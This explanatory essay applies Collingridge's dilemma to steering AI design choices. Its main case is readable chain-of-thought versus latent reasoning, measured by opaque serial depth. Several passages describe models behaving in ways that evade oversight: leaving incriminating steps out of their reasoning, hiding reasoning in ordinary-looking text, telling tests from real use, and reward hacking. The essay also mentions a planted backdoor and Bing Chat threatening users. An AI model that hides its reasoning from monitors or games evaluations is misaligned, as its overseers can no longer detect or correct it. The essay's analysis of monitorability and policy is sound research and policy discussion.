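# The Collingridge Dilemma and the Steering of AI Technology Choices

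## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and what does it mean to steer AI?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It is now a standard reference in technology assessment, the field that studies the social effects of new technologies in the hope of influencing them.

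The dilemma applies to AI because some researchers want to influence how developers build AI systems as well as how people use them, and hope to push development toward designs that would be easier to keep safe. If they wait for proof that a design is dangerous, it may already be widely used by the time they have it. But by acting before then, they may needlessly give up a useful design or back a replacement that turns out worse.

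### The dilemma and its assumptions

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms from which Collingridge started. People must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The two conditions rarely hold at the same time. At first nobody knows enough about the harms to justify intervening, but, as Collingridge wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design or use, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time Collingridge wrote, the damage was obvious, but the car was hard to change because so many other technologies had come to depend on it.

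The information problem is the lack of foresight at the start, and the power problem is the lack of control later on. One can occur without the other. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes new technologies whose dangers were familiar from the start because they came from known pollutants or materials. Regulators had the knowledge they needed, and the fight was over control. Civilian nuclear power was closer to the reverse. Its worst accidents were rare and hard to analyse in advance, but a few technically competent organisations ran the plants, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

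David Collingridge (1945–2005) co-wrote a 1977 book with the physicist Ernest Braun, according to Wellcome Collection's catalogue page *David Collingridge*. Braun had founded the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham, where Collingridge developed his argument. Collingridge wanted people whom firms and governments usually leave out to have more influence over the direction technologies take, according to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). They also found that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

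That neglect matters because a reader who knows only the dilemma could easily conclude that control is hopeless. Collingridge meant it as the first step of an argument about how to keep technology controllable. He reasoned that because forecasts will fail, people should favour decisions whose mistakes they can find and correct cheaply. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that applies the dilemma to AI, also notes that he never called the dilemma insurmountable. Experience also counts against the idea that control is hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how industrial democracies have brought many environmental and safety risks under control since the 1970s, though often late. For example, they began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road.

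Croy rewrote the reasoning as a formal dilemma, which Collingridge never did. Either a technology is at an early stage, when control is impossible because nobody knows what to change, or it is at a late stage, when control is not feasible because change is expensive and slow. Croy objects to the "either/or", because many technologies fall between these stages, with some of their effects predictable and some of their design still open. His example is the electric car of 1990, whose consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. How serious the dilemma is therefore depends heavily on how new the technology really is.

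Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, dug further and identified three assumptions on which the dilemma rests:

- Time. A technology moves along a line from science to the market, with an early phase and a late one. Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.
- Knowledge. The knowledge that counts is factual knowledge of consequences, which people cannot have in any detail until the technology has developed.
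- Power. Control comes from outside, from actors such as politicians who act on the technology without taking part in making it, and their grip is firmer in the early phase.

Liebert and Schmidt doubt all three. Innovation has feedback loops and many participants, so the straight line is a poor model of it. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, and critics can examine that purpose long before anyone can measure effects. Researchers can also shape a technology from the inside. Liebert and Schmidt do not think anything could remove the dilemma completely, but their objections suggest where to look for room to act.

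### AI paradigms, steering and adapting

These designs are broader than any single product. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi called them "technological paradigms", borrowing the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. Dosi was dissatisfied with both the idea that market demand selects technologies and the idea that they simply follow from scientific advances. STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* summarises his alternative, in which technical and economic forces interact to produce a paradigm.

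In *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, Cimoli and Dosi (1995) later described what a paradigm contains. It includes a body of knowledge, much of it unwritten know-how, and a sense, shared by engineers in a field, of how to do things and how to improve them. It usually also includes a basic model of the product, which engineers refine over the years. Aircraft designers, for instance, have kept working on the same few characteristics, such as speed, range and take-off weight. Cimoli and Dosi call such a path of improvement a trajectory.

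By analogy, an AI paradigm is a broad way of building AI, defined by its architecture (the layout of its computations) and its training method. Developers can make many models within one paradigm. A larger model trained in the same way as its predecessor is a step along a trajectory. A model that computes or learns in a fundamentally different way may belong to another paradigm, though the border between paradigms is not always sharp.

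Cimoli and Dosi argue that engineers working within a paradigm tend to search close to what they already do, and that even large price changes alter their direction only a little. Lasting shocks to prices or demand can still irreversibly affect which paradigm wins, provided that an alternative exists. On this account, a subsidy or regulation has its best chance of steering AI while two paradigms are still competing, and may achieve little where there is only one.

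Steering means deliberately acting to change which AI paradigm people develop. Adapting means accepting whichever paradigm wins and fitting safety work to it, with better tests, monitoring and safeguards. The case for adapting is mostly about competition. If a dangerous design gives each developer that uses it an advantage, a safer but weaker rival design will struggle to find users, and working on it takes effort away from making the dangerous design less dangerous. The case for steering is that some designs may leave safety workers very little to adapt. A developer can also do both, by holding off on a risky design while improving safeguards for the one it has.

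Steering covers several acts that require different amounts of knowledge. The most modest is steering away from a feature, in which developers keep their paradigm but decline to add a property that looks dangerous. They need some reason to think the property is harmful, but they do not need to know what AI should look like instead.

Steering toward a specific alternative is more ambitious. A government or laboratory picks a rival design that it believes is safer and tries to make it good enough to displace the leading one. It then has to be right about both technologies, and hardly anyone has used the rival.

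Funders can also support a rival design at a modest scale so that developers could still switch to it later. Genus and Stirling draw this approach from Collingridge, whose views they think fit a policy of preserving alternatives better than one of picking winners. The money may go to designs that nobody ever needs, and choosing which ones to fund still takes some foresight.

### Readable and latent reasoning

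One current choice in AI design, whether a model reasons in words that people can read, shows how the dilemma arises in practice.

Nearly all of the most capable AI systems use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates the list at every position using the positions before it. The top layer's output is called the hidden state. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) writes the hidden state at position t as hₜ and the probabilities for the next token as softmax(W hₜ). The model multiplies hₜ by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.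 A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Each run of the model, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers in order, so the model can do only so many steps in a row before it has to produce a token. Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write out intermediate reasoning as text and take that text back in as input before it answers. In a transformer, this text is the only route by which the results of later layers can return to earlier ones, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes. If a problem needs enough steps in sequence, the model has to use the text as working memory. People can usually understand the text because models first learn language from human writing.

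A reasoning model's written chain of thought works as a safety measure, though nobody designed it as one. Developers can train these models by rewarding correct final answers without grading the reasoning directly, so a chain of thought may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Misbehaving models have written phrases such as "Let's hack", which an automated monitor can flag. But a chain of thought is an incomplete record, and a model may leave out the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues also expect written reasoning to be necessary for fewer tasks as models become able to do more within a single pass.

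In latent reasoning, a model does some or all of its reasoning without producing text. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues developed at Meta, the model feeds hₜ straight back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. It repeats this several times, then returns to ordinary text for the rest of its answer. The researchers first trained the model on solutions worked out in words. They then replaced the first step of each solution with these fed-back inputs, called "continuous thoughts", then the first two steps, and so on. The training objective did not require a continuous thought to contain the same content as the sentence it replaced, so there may be no hidden English sentence for a monitor to recover. The extreme form of latent reasoning, in which the readable chain disappears altogether, is often called neuralese.

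Developers have reasons to want latent reasoning. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes written reasoning as wasteful because the model uses computation on words like "the" and "is" and has to compress a rich list of numbers into one token after every pass. A continuous thought can also represent several possible next steps at once, while a written chain tends to follow only one. Hao and colleagues tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they built to require searching through a web of linked statements. Coconut was more accurate than chain of thought and generated far fewer tokens. Their model was GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, so the experiment showed that the idea can work but not whether it would be worthwhile in a leading system.

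The information problem applies here because nobody knows how much safety developers would lose along with the readable text. Korbak and colleagues list basic open questions, including how best to measure monitorability (how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing) and whether the most serious harms require long reasoning at all. Readable text might also be replaceable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee on a Coconut-style model with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an experimenter plants. Ramjee could detect misaligned reasoning by analysing the model's continuous states, even when the output looked harmless. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the method would detect flaws that arise without being planted.

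Part of the information problem with AI is that companies keep some relevant facts about their architectures private. Collingridge's car example doesn't include this problem, because in 1908 the facts about the car's effects did not exist yet. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* therefore asks AI companies to report, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought. Such disclosure could reduce the information problem without anyone having to predict the future.

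The power problem is unusual in AI because entrenchment, which favored the harmful technology in the case of the car, protects the readable design for now. That design is already established, while latent reasoning, the feature that worries safety researchers, is new. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives a reason why this protection may weaken. Latent designs are at a heavy disadvantage in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and pre-training used to take almost all of the computing budget. Companies have since moved far more computation into the later stages of training, where latent designs do not face the same handicap. If latent reasoning became the cheaper way to build a strong model, software and expertise would build up around it, and any developer that went back to written reasoning would probably lose performance. Developers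 can therefore decline latent reasoning most easily now, but the evidence against it is also weakest now.

Korbak and colleagues responded with a mild form of steering away from a feature. They suggested that developers consider monitorability when deciding whether to proceed with a new architecture, and explain the decision in the system card, the report a company publishes with a model. They did not ask for a ban, and they warned that an unconditional promise to preserve today's chains of thought could get in the way of better safety methods. Many of them work for the companies that would have to hold back, so this is the steering from the inside that Liebert and Schmidt favor. Insiders learn about a design before regulators do, but they also work under commercial pressure to adopt whatever performs best. The request became a practical matter in September 2026, when a press report suggested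 that OpenAI's Astra model might combine written reasoning with a latent loop (see *What is neuralese?*).

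## What can be known about an AI design before it is widely used?

Some knowledge of an AI design's harms is available early, although Collingridge expected such knowledge to come late. Before training anything, engineers can work out some structural properties from the plans and draw on lessons from similar past decisions. Behaviour is harder to predict, but researchers can observe it in small models before a company builds a large one. Effects on users and the institutions around them appear only once a system is in wide use. Collingridge's car example was about these effects. Someone who wants to steer AI therefore needs to know which of these kinds of knowledge is relevant to the harm they fear.

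### Counting the steps nobody can read

Some fear that a model using latent reasoning could do a great deal of thinking that people cannot see. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of this hidden thinking a design allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a token of text. Only steps that must wait for earlier ones count, so the many calculations a model does in parallel do not add to its depth.

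The three Google DeepMind researchers took the idea from complexity theory, which studies how hard computational problems are. They treat a model as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines at most two numbers. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so they use the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, any model would look shallow, because a huge table could list the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any working circuit within the size limit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

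The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply a simple function. Each unit in the second hidden layer takes four steps, one to multiply four numbers by weights, two to add the products in pairs, and one to apply the function. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The whole network therefore takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

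*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives a coarser count of the serial steps in Qwen3-235B, a large open model from China. It counts a whole matrix multiplication, in which the model multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned weights, as one step. Each of the model's 94 layers performs five serial operations: three in attention, which draws information from earlier tokens, and two in the part that processes each token separately. One forward pass therefore takes 94 × 5 = 470 steps.

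If the model writes out ten thousand tokens of reasoning, its opaque serial depth is still 470, because a readable token comes between each pass and the next. In a Coconut-style model, no token separates the passes, so k latent steps give a depth of 470 × k. Twenty-two latent steps give a depth of 10,340, which exceeds the limit of 10,000 that *13 Arguments* sets for models that reason through text. If a model can also store hidden states, read them later and build on them, its depth has no fixed limit.

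A finer count appears in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research. For a standard transformer it gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms are there because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. A model with 94 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens comes out at 94 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 7,520. The difference between 470 and 7,520 comes from counting a matrix multiplication as one step or as many, so depth figures are comparable only when people have counted them in the same way.

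This measure is attractive for steering because it is available early. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator needs only the architecture, runs in a few seconds, and overestimates the hand-calculated bounds by about 28 per cent. The bound also stays fairly stable as models grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 at no more than 11,662, only 2.6 times the bound for the one-billion-parameter version. Redwood's researchers found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. A switch to latent reasoning would multiply the figure by the number of hidden steps, and a developer could calculate this before spending anything on training.

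Depth is much less informative about danger. A deep model can reason at length unseen, but it may not do so, or may not do so for anything harmful. Complexity theory provides some link between depth and danger. If widely held conjectures are right, shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems, so a shallow model should struggle to do much planning within a single pass. But the theory doesn't give a depth at which a model becomes dangerous.

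The measure also raises false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it performs a long series of calculations that each take very little compute, which Redwood's researchers regard as a flaw in their definition. A low score can also mislead, because Redwood Research counts a token as readable if the model learned to produce it from human text or similar material, even if later training has made the chain of thought illegible in practice. That choice lets people determine a model's depth before training begins, but it means the measure does not reflect how training changes the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer could in principle hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking sentences.

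The press report described Astra as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. Sixty layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once, so how many times a model loops matters more than whether it loops at all. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Redwood's researchers think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, and they cannot tell whether depth explains its lower monitorability. Because GPT-4's architecture is not public, they would prefer companies to state depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public architecture.

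### Past decisions, small models and wide use

Collingridge thought people could avoid big mistakes by studying similar decisions, even when they knew little about how the new technology would perform. Genus and Stirling list the cases he compared, including prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. All had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a dependence on specialised infrastructure, which make mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

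Frontier AI has at least some of these features. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than a hundred experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and announced investments in data centres total hundreds of billions. But a company faces such costs whether its model reasons in words or in hidden states. Collingridge's warning signs are therefore a reason for caution about large AI projects in general, but they give little help in choosing between the two designs.

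Researchers can help inform that choice by building small models of both designs and comparing them. When *13 Arguments* reviewed the experiments, Coconut and a looped design by Geiping and colleagues had both scored unimpressively on benchmarks, and nobody had scaled up either one. A sceptic could reasonably take this as a sign that latent reasoning is hard to make work.

The history of chain of thought is a reason not to assume that results from small models will hold for large ones. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results only at around 100 billion parameters. Anyone who had tested the technique only on small models would have dismissed it. Safety findings may also fail to carry over, since a monitor that can decode the hidden states of a tiny model may not be able to decode those of a large one.

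Testing the full-sized model removes the difference in scale, but pre-release tests still do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap." They report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers can miss a dangerous capability even when they look for it.

Other effects depend on many people using a system over time. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness and reduced social contact. They also cite early evidence that people who rely on AI tools may come to trust the output without enough scrutiny. Studying the architecture would not have revealed these effects, because the same transformer can run a companion or a coding assistant, and so could a model with latent reasoning. Some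 of what is learned latest therefore has little to do with the choice of AI paradigm, and choosing a different paradigm would probably not have prevented the harm.

### What safety writers expected

Steering toward a particular design requires forecasting both what developers will be able to build and what might go wrong. People worried about AI safety long before large language models existed, so some of their expectations can now be compared with what has happened.

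The best-known book of that period, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), centres on a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed final goal. In its most famous illustration, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Much of the book deals with how programmers could give such an agent human values. Bostrom also considered other routes to superintelligence, including software copies of human brains. The general-purpose systems that companies later built, however, learned first by predicting human writing. They learned a great deal about human language and values before anyone gave them a task, and many people first encountered them as chatbots.

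*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2014, suggests which methods early steering might have favored. In it, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, imagined a bank whose mortgage algorithm turns out to discriminate by race. They noted that if the algorithm were a complicated neural network, it might be nearly impossible to find out why, whereas a programmer could inspect a decision tree or a Bayesian network far more easily. They were right that neural networks are hard to inspect, and they were not proposing that governments choose between these methods. But a funder who backed decision trees for this reason would have backed a method that never came close to the general abilities of language models. A policy strong enough to hold back neural networks would also have held back language models' readable reasoning, which safety researchers now want to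 keep.

Readable reasoning was an unplanned benefit. Earlier language models were often recurrent, meaning they carried a hidden state forward from one word to the next. The designers of the transformer dropped recurrence in 2017, largely because models train much faster when a computer processes all the tokens of a text at once. Dropping recurrence pushed long reasoning into text, and the text is readable because developers trained their models on human writing, which was plentiful and useful. Neither choice required them to think about oversight, and an advocate of readable AI in 2014 would have had no obvious reason to favour the design that eventually provided it.

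Other predictions from the period have held up better. Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well under test and differently once it was free to act. Models that can tell a test from real use have one of the abilities this would require, though that does not show they intend to deceive anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Language models now exploit loopholes in their evaluations similarly. These warnings still applied after the paradigm changed because they were about incentives that can arise in many designs. Forecasts of how the systems would work were less accurate, and funders rely on such forecasts when choosing which paradigm to back.

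More recent forecasts are also of limited use. *13 Arguments* cites a prediction market that gave a 91 per cent chance that transformers would still lead language modelling by 2026, which they did. Another market gave a 47 per cent chance that the first AIs to transform society would reason mainly in text. Traders could predict that transformers would last a little longer, but they gave nearly even odds on the question that matters most for steering.

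This record mainly casts doubt on picking a winning design years in advance. A developer who declines to add latent reasoning to an existing kind of model doesn't have to predict nearly as far ahead, because the model and its readable text can already be studied. The developer could still be wrong about whether the text is worth the lost performance.

### When a technology changes the values used to judge it

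In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek argue that technologies affect the values by which people judge them, whereas the argument so far has assumed that those values stay the same. This makes the information problem harder, because nobody knows at an early stage how a technology will change people's values, and by the time they know, they may be judging it by standards it helped to form.

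Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera, which Google sold to a limited group of testers in 2013. Few people had used the device, but many argued about it online, and Kudina and Verbeek looked at how people were giving privacy new meanings in response to it. They call this "morality in the making" and think it allows a modest form of anticipation. An assessor can watch values begin to shift as soon as people encounter a technology, without guessing what a distant generation will think.

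Online comments about Google Glass give assessors something to study between the laboratory and mass use, but this evidence has limits. People who comment online are not a representative sample of a device's eventual users. Google also stopped selling Glass to ordinary consumers in 2015, so nobody could learn whether the new ideas about privacy would last once the glasses were common.

Readable reasoning may be an example of the same process. Few people had reason to value a model's written reasoning before models produced any, but safety researchers now treat it as something to protect. But after some years with capable systems whose reasoning they can't read, users and regulators might stop seeing that as a loss. A later review could then approve the design because standards had changed, even without new evidence that it was safe.

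### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that fail or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious risks.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that measures taken early might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that acting early can entrench ineffective measures. A bad rule, like a technology, can therefore become hard to change, which is easy to overlook because Collingridge's dilemma focuses on the technology. The 2025 edition also mentioned two arrangements that might ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of a risk triggers protections agreed in advance. In the other, developers must provide evidence of safety before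 release, so a lack of evidence delays the product rather than the rule.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It postpones work on some risks until more is known about the relevant capabilities. This plan assumes that researchers will foresee those risks in time if safety research speeds up alongside AI. That assumption is also a forecast, but forecasts about particular capabilities are easier to check than forecasts about which paradigm will become dominant.

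*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to resolving the dilemma by requiring strong evidence before governments adopt demanding rules. The paper responds to politicians, academics and investors who favor this approach. One of them, the investor Martin Casado, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

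According to Casper and colleagues, requiring strong evidence before regulating AI favours delay because the available evidence is biased. Companies control much of that evidence. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also know more about effects that are easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no direct evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its next launch. Industries facing regulation have also called for more research to gain time, as tobacco companies did.

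Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

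The comparison with tobacco is the weaker part of Casper and colleagues' case. It shows that companies can have a motive to ask for more research, but people can also ask for it sincerely, and the evidence against smoking in the 1960s was far stronger than today's evidence against latent reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues, whose article they criticise, are also less opposed to early action than the dispute suggests. They ask for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal", but they support incident reporting and monitoring, and leave open what part regulators should play in them. The disagreement over these measures is therefore about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence.

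Companies might object that even reporting requirements are a burden and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures on the list. They also argue that if the resulting information persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working as it should.

For latent reasoning, a rule requiring companies to publish their models' opaque serial depth would be process regulation. A government could adopt it without first proving that deep models are dangerous, and researchers could use the figures to check whether monitorability falls as depth rises. A legal maximum for depth would be substantive regulation, and nobody yet has the evidence to say what it should be.

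## Why do technologies become hard to change, and is AI already there?

Waiting for better evidence about a design is safe only if people can still change the design when the evidence arrives. Some parts of AI are harder to change than others. Companies have put so much money into large data centres that it is already hard to move away from training very large models in them. The transformer is less entrenched. Developers can also still choose between written and latent reasoning, because most of what they have built around language models would work with either. If they lose that choice, it will probably be because a company that went back would lose its place in the market, not because anything would be hard to rebuild.

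### Collingridge's sources of inflexibility

Collingridge's main explanation, as Croy presents it, was entrenchment, in which other things come to depend on a technology and make it hard to alter or replace. Someone who wanted to replace the petrol engine in 1980 also had to think about refineries, filling stations, mechanics' training and suburbs whose planners had assumed that everyone could drive.

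Genus and Stirling point to other causes that Collingridge identified but later writers have tended to leave out. One is competition between firms or countries. When all the competitors assume that a technology is the future, they compete to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives, and influential people become less inclined to question it. Dogmatism has a similar effect. Experts often work for the organisations that have committed to a technology, and where outside scrutiny is weak, they can avoid criticism of it.

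Long lead times and large scale, the warning signs from Collingridge's case studies, also make a technology inflexible, though large units can be cheap to run. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners who feared shortages forecast generous growth in demand and built big power stations to meet it. Consumers got used to plentiful electricity and used more, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Saving energy or building smaller local plants then looked riskier than it was. AI companies could fall into the same trap with data centres, since they justify new capacity by expected demand, and people tend to find uses for capacity when it is plentiful.

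### Arthur's model of lock-in

Collingridge was mostly concerned with how difficult and expensive it is to change a technology once somebody has decided to change it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur asked why a market may stay with one technology even though every buyer is free to choose another.

Suppose that technologies A and B compete for buyers who arrive one at a time and cannot wait. Half of the buyers belong to group R, who value A at 10 and B at 7. The other half, group S, value A at 7 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone, perhaps because its makers learn from experience. If n_A people have adopted A and n_B have adopted B, a buyer from group S compares 7 + n_A with 10 + n_B, and chooses A when

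n_A − n_B > 3.

When A leads by 3, group S is indifferent. When A leads by 4, group S also chooses A. Both groups now choose A, so its lead can only grow. This is lock-in, where new adopters choose the leading technology even if they would otherwise prefer a rival. B can become locked in the same way.

The order in which buyers arrive can decide which technology wins. In a market of eight buyers, four from each group, A leads four to nothing if group R comes first. Group S then values A at 11 and B at 10, so all eight buyers end up with A. If group S comes first, all eight end up with B. If the groups alternate, the market splits four to four, and either technology could still win.

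An observer who doesn't know who will arrive next sees A's lead go up or down by one at random with each buyer until one technology is 4 ahead. From an even start, this takes 4 × 4 = 16 buyers on average if indifferent buyers keep to their original preference. A's chance of winning is (4 + A's lead) ÷ 8, so it is 50 per cent at the start and 75 per cent once A is two ahead. The observer can be sure that one technology will take the market but can't tell which, even knowing exactly what everybody wants.

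In an earlier version of the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) considered what a government could do about this. The timing of a subsidy matters more than its size. With the numbers above, if everyone who chooses B receives a subsidy worth 1 from the start, A needs a lead of 5 to lock in while B needs only 3, and A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. Once A leads by 50, the same subsidy has no effect, because even group S would need a subsidy of more than 47 to choose B. A subsidy large enough to revive B could also eventually drive A out, so a government that wants to keep both in use has very little room for error.

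So far neither outcome is clearly worse, since half of the buyers would have preferred the other one. Arthur also gave a version in which the market settles on the technology with less potential. Everyone values A at 10 at first, and its value rises by 1 for every ten adopters. B starts at 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. With thirty adopters each, the two would be worth the same, and with ninety each, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But the first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that, so nobody finds out how good B could have become.

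This depends on the gains continuing. Arthur noted that if a technology stops improving with use, two rivals can share a market indefinitely. Anyone applying the model to AI therefore has to ask whether the leading design is still benefiting from its lead.

### What the critics leave standing

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became the standard because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Employers bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had bought. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never caught on, although experiments suggested that it was much faster.

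*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. *Path Dependence*, Douglas Puffert's survey of the dispute, agrees that David relied on dubious experiments. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of at most 6 per cent, while Donald Norman, an ergonomics specialist, puts it at about 10 per cent. Puffert defends the theory of lock-in but accepts that switching keyboards would cost more than it gained.

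Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the theory, arguing that in the version where B would have been better, an owner who sees B's potential has a reason to sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Buyers can also agree to switch together. On this argument, the worse technology wins only if nobody can foresee the mistake or nobody could profit from preventing it.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, separated three claims that they thought people were confusing. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second degree, people regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, they could have chosen better with what they knew at the time, or could still gain by changing course but don't. Margolis and Liebowitz regard only the third as a market failure, and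 they doubt that anyone has documented a case of it.

Puffert's best candidate for a third-degree case is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. By one historian's estimate, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the small wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The savings would also have been small until most of the small wagons were gone. They disappeared only after the state nationalised both the railways and the mines. Whether this is a third-degree case depends on what it would have cost to change the rules earlier, which nobody has worked out.

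These criticisms weaken the claim that markets often choose the wrong product more than they weaken Collingridge's argument. A technology whose dangers nobody could foresee is a second-degree case by definition. Economists may be right that no market failed, but people still have to live with the harm or pay to remove it. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis propose is also less likely to work for safety, because the owner of a better keyboard can charge the typists who use it, while a safer AI design may mostly protect people who never buy it.

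### Johnston's criticism

The coal wagons stayed in use partly because of property law, which bears on an early criticism of Collingridge. In 1984 Johnston charged him with separating technology from society, as though machines developed by themselves and society then tried to control them from outside. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling, who quote this reply, find it somewhat defensive.

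Collingridge stated the dilemma from an outsider's point of view, which *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* contrasts with later research on how social groups shape a technology while they are making it. But two of the sources of inflexibility he identified, competition and dogmatism, concern people and organisations. Genus and Stirling add that the technologies he considered inflexible typically came out of closed dealings between policymakers and large firms. He did not, however, have a developed account of how such institutions work.

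Johnston's criticism affects where to look for entrenchment in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of AI risk, points out that lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from coordination, sunk costs, routines and systems of governance. An inventory of only chips and programs would miss most of these.

### Chips and data centres

Chips and data centres are the slowest part of AI to change. Chip designers and the few companies that can afford large data centres control them, and developing a new chip or building a new site usually takes years. Buyers have some choice of supplier. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many similar calculations at once, as the default for training frontier models, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips as credible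 alternatives. But these specialised chips are less flexible than GPUs and tie users to the maker's own software.

A buyer who changes supplier still gets a machine for multiplying large tables of numbers. According to the same survey, neuromorphic chips, which imitate the intermittent firing of nerve cells, can't run frontier-scale language models today. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes research on chips designed specifically for transformers. If companies bought these chips in large numbers, it would become more expensive to abandon that architecture.

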